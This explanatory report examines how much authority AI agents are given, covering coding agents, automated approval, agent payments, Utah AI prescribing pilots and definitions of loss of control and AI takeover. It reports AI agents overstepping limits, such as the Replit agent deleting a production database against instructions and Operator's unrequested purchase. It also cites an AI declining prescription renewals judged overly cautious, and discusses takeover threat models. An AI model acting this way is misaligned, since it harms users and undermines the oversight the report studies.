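# How much authority AI systems have been given, and how to tell if a threshold for catastrophe has been crossed

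## What does it mean to give an AI system authority, and what would count as a catastrophe?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, making payments or setting other agents to work. Agents are a recent product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent ones at the end of 2025, and 24 of them had come out or gained major new powers to act within the previous two years. A plain chatbot only produces text for a person to read, so it usually does harm only when somebody acts on its output, but an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. Some researchers worry about a much larger danger, that people could lose the ability to stop such systems at all, perhaps within a few years.

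Whether that worry is justified depends partly on how much authority AI systems already hold, and partly on what would count as a disaster. People use the key terms loosely, and "agent" has no agreed definition. The definition above follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Staufer and colleagues use a stricter one. To enter their catalogue, a product had to do most of a task alone, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change something in its environment, and cope with vague or unfamiliar requests. Anthropic's definition is more useful here because it leaves open how independently people let an agent work, while the stricter one requires some independence.

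### Capability, authority, autonomy and unauthorized action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one example. A programmer describes a change to software, and the agent reads and edits the files and runs commands to test the result.

An agent's capability is what it is *able* to do. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind Claude Code at the turn of 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Newer models have since overtaken it, but the example is useful because Anthropic measured Claude Code in use at about the same time.

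An AI system's delegated authority consists of the decisions people permit it to make and the resources they let it control. In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve every action. Users could also switch on automatic approval, which gave the same model much more authority. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a study of supply chains, distinguishes authority to interpret a situation, to plan and execute, and to coordinate the work of others. A coding agent might have permission to decide which error reports matter, to write the fix, or to divide the work among other agents.

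An AI system's exercised autonomy is how far it in fact acts without a person approving or correcting it. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish this from authority, which settles which decisions an agent may make, while autonomy is how independently it carries them out. For example, a programmer can switch on automatic approval but still watch every line and step in whenever something looks wrong. Anthropic roughly measured autonomy by the length of a "turn", the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than roughly 42 minutes.

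Anthropic compares those 42 minutes with METR's five hours and infers a "deployment overhang", a gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy users give it. The gap may well be real, but the two figures don't measure its size. Five hours is how long the task would take a human, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, and an agent can do hours of human work in much less time. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences. And METR's figure is for tasks the model completes only half the time, so users who give it less autonomy may simply need it to be more reliable.

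An agent can also act without permission. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, describe how another coding agent, from the company Replit, wiped an entire production database (the live data a business runs on) after its user had told it to change nothing. Their distinction between affordances and permissions helps explain how that could happen. An *affordance* is an opportunity to affect the world that an agent's environment provides, such as a working connection to the database. A *permission* is an authorization to use it. The Replit agent had the affordance but not the permission, and only a written instruction was there to keep it from changing the database. A default like Claude Code's adds an actual barrier by holding each action until someone approves it.

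So an agent's delegated authority is different from the list of systems it can reach. A long unsupervised run also doesn't show that an agent has exceeded its authority, since its user may have wanted it to run that way.

### Levels of autonomy

The most widely used scale for autonomy comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The scale ranks agents by the role left to the user. The last column below applies it to a coding agent whose user wants a broken checkout page fixed.

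| Level | User's role | What the user still does | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, calling on the agent for help | Suggests code as the programmer types |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Fixes the payment code while the programmer redoes the form |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction by message, often with no way to take over directly | Plans and writes the repair, stopping to ask about preferences |
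| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | Repairs and tests alone, then asks before publishing |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | Repairs, tests and publishes |

Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer can build an agent at any of the five levels of autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one that does sums in the background all day, unsupervised, has a lot. If that is right, nobody has to supervise models less just because they become more capable.

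This seems correct as a conceptual point, and a little evidence supports it. Trumpler and colleagues scored the autonomy of agents running firms in a simulated beer supply chain and found only a weak link between autonomy and a firm's costs. More autonomy helped the firms far from the customer and hurt those close to it. But this is only one game, and costs are an imperfect measure of capability.

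In practice, the developer often doesn't decide the level. According to the AI Agent Index website, business agents are at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. Claude Code's users can also raise its level by changing a setting. The level therefore depends more on the particular deployment than on the product.

The upper levels can also overstate how much control the user has. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who click "yes" without reading, and they point out that an agent that needs one easy approval to earn money may be about as risky as one that needs none. In their proposed test, an evaluator first gives the agent no help, then adds more until it passes a set of tasks, and assigns the level based on the least help it needed. The evaluator also can't tell from the score alone whether the agent needed help because its designers made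 it ask or because it isn't very good.

A bigger limitation, for anyone interested in catastrophe, is that the scale describes how much independence an agent's designers *intended*, so it has no place for the deletion by the Replit agent. An agent built for level 2 that acts against instructions does not become a level 5 agent, because nobody chose to give it that much independence.

### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and takeover

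California has put numbers on the word "catastrophic". California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of such a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

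- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause doesn't require the AI system to act autonomously, since a human can carry out the act. The clause on crimes applies only when the system actually acts autonomously, and the clause on evading control covers conduct nobody permitted. The act deliberately excludes some harms, including those from information that is publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they would cost $2 billion in total.

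SB 53 also covers incidents of "loss of control" that cause death or bodily injury, but it does not define the phrase. In ordinary terms, loss of control means that people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how bad or lasting the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes the deleted database. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the database.

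Stix and colleagues tried to settle the matter by looking at what researchers describe when they write about losing control. From 130 works they extracted 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on. They rated these on two scales. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. They then proposed three degrees:

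- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Their examples are the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all four are human extinction.

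Both scales run from 0 to 100 and use economic cost as a proxy. The score is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $1 scores 0, $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds a little under 7 points. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to set the threshold.

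The categories are more useful than the chart. Stix and colleagues entered the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity because few scenarios say how long the harm lasts. The chart therefore has no place for an agent that copies itself from machine to machine, does almost no damage and survives every attempt to remove it, which should score low on severity and high on persistence. Stix and colleagues also conclude that deviation is not really loss of control, partly because no concrete scenario in the literature falls that low. But people who write detailed scenarios about AI pick dramatic ones, and even the least damaging of the 12 does $30 billion in damage.

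The dollar threshold also differs from California's. An incident that killed 60 people and cost $200 million would be well past the act's threshold for deaths but would still count as a deviation by its dollar cost.

An AI takeover is something else again. Paul Christiano, a researcher who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, defined the term when opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. As Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports the lecture, a takeover is a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth in the way that humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, the US president included, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. (Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.)

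This definition can apply even if nobody dies. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but considers a takeover terrible even if everyone survives, because it would end human self-determination. A bloodless takeover could therefore fall short of SB 53's figures. It would also be hard to classify on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, whose upper boundary is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could include permanent subjection, but they exclude human disempowerment from their analysis as too uncertain. The definition also applies regardless of how the AI systems gained power, whether they seized it or people delegated it piece by piece until they could no longer take it back.

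### Three meanings of "threshold"

A claim that AI has "crossed a dangerous threshold" can mean at least three things.

Crossing a threshold for catastrophe can mean that a model has reached some capability. Company safety policies usually use the term in this sense, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe thresholds of this kind. It can also mean that an event has happened, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths, or that the world has passed a point after which recovery is impossible, as would happen in a permanent takeover.

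Headlines tend to confuse an AI system's ability to take over with an actual takeover. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that, absent any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same interview, but the figure in its headline is for an actual takeover. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but they also differ because a system able to overthrow a government might not do it.

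A coding agent can cross any one of these thresholds without crossing the others. Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at finding unknown security flaws without help, which Anthropic gives as an example of the complex work customers assign to its models. An agent that can do this has crossed the capability threshold, even if it has harmed nobody and works on an isolated machine with a programmer who approves each command and can shut it down.

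A much weaker agent, closer to the one that deleted the database, could cause more than $1 billion in losses with one bad command if it were connected to a payment network. The operators might then disconnect it within the hour and rebuild from backups. The event would be catastrophic in scale, but people would recover from it, and the system would not have reached a dangerous level of capability. Stix and colleagues allow for something like this when they include "pure malfunctions", in which an AI system breaks down without pursuing any wrong goal, among the possible triggers of loss of control.

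The point of no return could also come before any visible harm. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. People might still be able to leave that state by withdrawing access. But if coding agents came to maintain the software behind power grids and banks, and eventually nobody could check their work or run those systems without them, that dependence could become irreversible while the grids and banks were still working normally.

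Developers can test a model for a capability before releasing it, and investigators can count deaths and financial losses after an incident, but there is no comparable way to measure the point of no return. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when control is lost, especially in advance.

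## How much independence do users give AI agents in everyday work?

The best evidence on how closely people supervise their agents is still Anthropic's February 2026 study, which combines two sets of data. One is a set of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish because it runs the product. It can see how long the agent worked, whether the user approved each step, and who stopped it. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming.

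The other set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending a message. These calls come from thousands of customers, and some involve medical records or financial trades, so they give a much broader picture. But Anthropic can't link separate calls into a session. It might see an agent issue a refund, for example, without learning how the rest of the job went or whether an employee checked the refund afterwards.

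### Approving less and interrupting more

The median turn in Claude Code lasted between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects it fell because many new users changed the mix of sessions, and because people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. If the holidays did have this effect, part of the near-doubling was seasonal.

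Experience makes more difference. Users with fewer than 50 sessions put Claude Code on full automatic approval roughly 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. This suggests that they still pay attention after they stop approving each action.

The two trends are consistent because interrupting can replace approving. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who have switched approval off can only correct the agent by stopping it midway. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still supervising, but in a different way.

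That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study counted only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent in 32% of cases. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. So the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch.

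Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for pausing, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Part of the supervision therefore depends on how Anthropic trained the model, and a new model that asked fewer questions would work more independently even if no user changed a setting.

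People are also less involved in harder work. In the API sample, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but people would presumably want to closely watch an agent that looks for security flaws.

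### Is there a deployment overhang?

Comparing Claude Code's 42-minute turns with METR's five-hour tasks can't settle whether there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. One of Anthropic's other arguments for an overhang is that the longest turns grew steadily. If capability alone set the limit, turn length should have jumped with each new model, so users were perhaps learning to trust abilities that existing models already had. But the product was also improving continuously, which could have produced the same steady growth.

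Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits an overhang, but it could also simply mean that the models got better and people needed to step in less.

A better test would keep the model the same and change only how people use it. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes close. A model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much the user had left to Claude's judgment. The rating was higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork apps for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average across all conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's less powerful models, the gap was still 0.26 points.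 For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt.

This is decent evidence that many users use less of a model's independence than they could, though 0.26 points on a five-point scale is modest, and the ratings don't measure whether the single-prompt blog posts were any good. The overhang is also probably largest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. In law or medicine, as Anthropic points out, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so a user who supervises the agent closely may be acting sensibly however capable the model is.

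### What the average over tool calls hides

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls would take eight irreversible actions. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the probability of making all 1,000 calls without an irreversible action would be 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in others, about two of the eight would happen with nobody involved.

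Real agents vary more than this. One that answers customers' emails may do something irreversible every few minutes, while one that edits files with backups may never do so. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, such as sending a routine email, so the 0.8% is not an estimate of how often agents do something dangerous.

The average also gives more weight to agents that make more calls. Suppose 99 coding agents make 1,000 file edits each, and one other agent makes 10 bank transfers. The transfers are then about 0.01% of all calls, even if they are the only calls that could ruin someone. Anthropic acknowledges that its sampling overrepresents long workflows like those of the coding agents, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

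Rare uses can also drop out of the breakdown by risk. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each call from 1 to 10, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and deploying fixes to live websites 3.6. To protect privacy, Anthropic excluded any group with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by one unusual company would not show up as a group.

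Claude's labels may overstate or understate human involvement. Anthropic's researchers checked by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved. But it sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was, for example because the agent was moderating a message that a human had written. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real attacks, and Claude's labels don't separate the two.

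The study also covers only one provider, and its data end in early 2026, before much stronger models came out in the middle of that year.

### The move to automated approval

Agents have become more independent since then, although later studies measure different things and no single series tracks the change. The clearest shift is a Claude Code setting, announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, that lets an automated check review each action in place of the user. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about every action.

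In August, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The older default, under which a person approved every action, had already stopped working as intended. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off entirely, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. (The 25% isn't comparable with February's figures of 20% to 40% for automatic approval, because it counts only how sessions start.)

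Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment gives better evidence. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

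The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that the check had allowed. Together they would have blocked 943, so adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. About 110 commands, a tenth of the total, would have got past both.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its product run for longer. It also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions weren't randomly assigned, and people may prefer manual approval for riskier work.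 But the experiment alone casts doubt on February's reassuring 73%, because some of the people "involved" in those calls were probably clicking yes without reading.

### Who makes the decisions

People pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a particular action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

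A prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and in 2% of sessions the average was over 100. People who knew more about the task's subject delegated more, with a typical prompt leading to about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. This shift matters for risk because a mistake in deployed software can affect other people immediately, before anyone has the chance to catch it that they usually have with a draft.

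Users may have less say over the plan than the 70% suggests. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026, asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of a coding agent. Four analytical decisions and the final recommendation each had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor on each, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

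More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. A classifier that reads transcripts could easily label decisions like these as the user's. The sample was small, at 50 people, and following the agent was not a mistake, since both answers were defensible.

### Larger tasks and unattended agents

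People are also giving agents larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, and used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

That huge increase exaggerates the change in typical use, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one big one, even if their average request stays the same size. It also reflects the work users asked for, which the agents may not have completed. Most users still work with one agent at a time. In one week in June, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two running at once. Fewer than 1% of the individual users of ChatGPT and Codex had used Codex at all in the previous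 four weeks, so heavy delegation was still uncommon.

Much of the checking now seems to happen after the agent has finished. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed records of programmers' work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Human review had become the bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Reviewing finished code guards against bad code, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions the agent took while working, such as deleting a database.

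These usage studies probably understate how independent agents have become, because they focus on interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts. Companies also build agents into automated pipelines that start without anyone typing anything, and people are least likely to be watching these agents. Anthropic left such use out of its study of expertise while noting that it makes up a substantial share of activity, and Johnston and colleagues excluded it when measuring how long agents run.

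The latest AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, offers some evidence on products outside coding. It places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 of the five-level autonomy scale, and browser agents at levels 4 to 5 because users have few chances to step in once a task is under way. It groups Claude Code with the chat agents, but in auto mode Claude Code now looks more like level 4, where the user mainly clears obstacles.

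The Index describes what products allow rather than what people do with them. Its researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 facts they looked for, and the gaps were concentrated in safety and how agents interact with other systems. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the system acting as an agent.

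## Where do AI systems already spend money, treat patients, decide public cases or direct weapons?

Programmers can usually undo a coding agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of the files. Payments, drug treatments, false accusations of fraud and missile launches are often much harder to undo, so authority in these areas tends to carry more risk than authority over code.

Many of the systems that hold such authority, such as stock-trading programs, benefit-scoring systems and missile defenses, mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, and are not AI agents like Claude Code. Some are decades old. Their long record, which newer agents lack, includes some serious failures of human supervision.

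### Money

An agent can buy things once its user gives it a way to pay. Visa's program requires the payment network to recognize the agent and authorize it according to the cardholder's instructions. BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026* lists spending limits, approved merchants and product categories as examples of these instructions. The agent completes purchases within those limits itself, even if the shopper is offline. A Mastercard executive quoted in The Nightly's *Payment giants are preparing for a world where AI agents book flights* describes agents that buy a product when its price falls below a preset level.

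A spending limit can cap the loss, but it doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing. The purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without permission was small enough to pass almost any limit. A limit on each purchase also doesn't cap total spending. An agent that may spend up to $50 per purchase, with no daily limit, can spend $5,000 in 100 purchases.

Merchants can refund a purchase and card issuers can reverse a charge, but the rules for purchases by AI agents are unsettled. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50. However, use is unauthorized only if the user lacks the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority, and a shopper who gave an agent the card will find it hard to argue that the agent had none. American Express has promised to back purchases by registered agents, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic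 Commerce at Scale*. Visa's guidance to banks, *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026), still treats it as an open question how disputes should work when the customer is absent at the moment of payment.

Agents can also pay from cryptocurrency wallets. The agent's software has access to a cryptographic key that signs payments, and once the network confirms a payment, only the recipient can return the money. The most dependable limit on losses is therefore the wallet's balance, since an owner who puts in $100 can lose at most $100.

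It is unclear how much AI agents spend. Visa predicted that millions of consumers would be using them to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, but Visa earns fees on purchases. PYMNTS reports that the card networks don't expect agents to transform checkout immediately. Visa sees a primary use in payments between businesses, where an agent can start a payment directly from an invoice.

Blockchain payments are easier to count because they are public, but the counts can be misleading. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase announced in December 2025 that x402, its protocol that lets software pay for online services, had handled over 100 million payments. Visa's *Agentic Payments*, which uses data up to April 21, 2026, excludes tests and "wash" activity, in which people trade with themselves to make a service look busy. It notes that the raw totals are higher. A payment record also doesn't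 show whether a person approved the payment first.

Automated trading involves far more money. By common estimates, high-frequency trading firms account for around half of US share trading, and nobody approves each order. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to have automatic checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits.

The trading firm Knight Capital had inadequate versions of those checks in 2012, when a botched software update led its system to turn 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million and needed investors to rescue it within days. The New York Stock Exchange canceled the trades in only six stocks, because its rules allowed this only for trades at prices far from normal. But the loss was less than half of the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk,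 and the wider market kept operating.

### Medicine

Utah has been unusually explicit about what AI systems may do, because a company that wants an exemption from the state's rules has to sign an agreement that sets out its system's tasks and safeguards. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, fill in a health history and upload photos of their faces. The system then recommends a treatment, and the prescription can go straight to a pharmacy.

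The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin, and it treats only adults, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients who need other kinds of medication go to a human clinician.

Supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 or so, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

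Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4% in the second stage, about 20 of the 500 patients would receive a prescription that a physician would have changed. For acne this is a small risk, since a physician would normally see the case within a day and could tell the patient to stop using the cream. In the third stage, a clinician would see most cases outside the sample only if the patient did badly. Nolla has patients check in weekly and passes those who aren't improving to its clinicians.

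The first stage is too small to rule out rare dangers. Even if physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce none in 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, says the company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That would be much stronger evidence if outsiders could check how the company judged those cases.

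Utah's earlier program, agreed with the company Doctronic in January 2026, covers renewals. It is narrower in that the AI can only extend a licensed provider's existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, and can't change the treatment or renew controlled drugs. But the 191 drugs it can renew include psychiatric medications and treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure, so a mistake could do more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream. For example, the AI might renew a drug that is no longer safe because the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since a doctor chose it.

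Doctronic's AI system for renewing prescriptions in Utah had little autonomy for most of the year, although *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls it an autonomous AI agent. The program's first phase covers 250 patients, and a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the program was still in that phase after seven months. The agreement allowed for more authority later, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request.

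The early results are encouraging. Over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the recommendation, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious, so most of its errors were on the side of caution. Doctronic says it can "tune the system" to approve more, but that could also let through more bad renewals.

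The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. They were also reviewing an answer the AI had already given. They may have followed it, like the analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, so their agreement is weak evidence that a physician starting from scratch would have decided the same way. Utah has begun an independent review.

In the second phase, Doctronic will check 10% of cases. If the remaining 3% of renewals were mistakes, there would be about 30 in every 1,000 renewals, and Doctronic would catch about three. Pharmacists can catch some of the others. According to Healthesystems, AI renewals are labeled, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a physician.

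In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. That argument will no longer apply once the second phase begins. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, recorded no serious safety incidents, but because physicians were reviewing every refill, this is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

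The legal position is also uncertain. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the rules against AI handling prescriptions and that the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled it won't intervene. But the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and she asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review. Nolla's agreement with the state (2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm to patients. However, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible for mistakes in the way a prescribing doctor is.

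For now, these programs involve hundreds of patients. Nolla hopes to expand to patients aged 13 and over. Fadul sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and flu, where the wrong drug could do more harm.

### Public decisions

Governments let computers decide cases long before the current generation of AI. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often with no official involved. MiDAS looked for discrepancies in people's records and sent questionnaires to those it flagged, some to online accounts they no longer checked. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Penalties reached four times the disputed amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

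The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these findings. Of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. If the two groups of cases were similar, human involvement roughly halved the error rate. Michigan eventually reversed the findings and refunded money, but some of the accused had already gone bankrupt.

From 2014, Polish job centers used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to 24 questions. The group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to figures from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks would also rarely change the results of an accurate system, so the low rate doesn't prove they were careless. But the questions were crude, and Panoptykon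 found that clerks had little time and feared having to justify a change to their superiors. The government scrapped the system in 2019, after the constitutional court had ruled against its legal basis.

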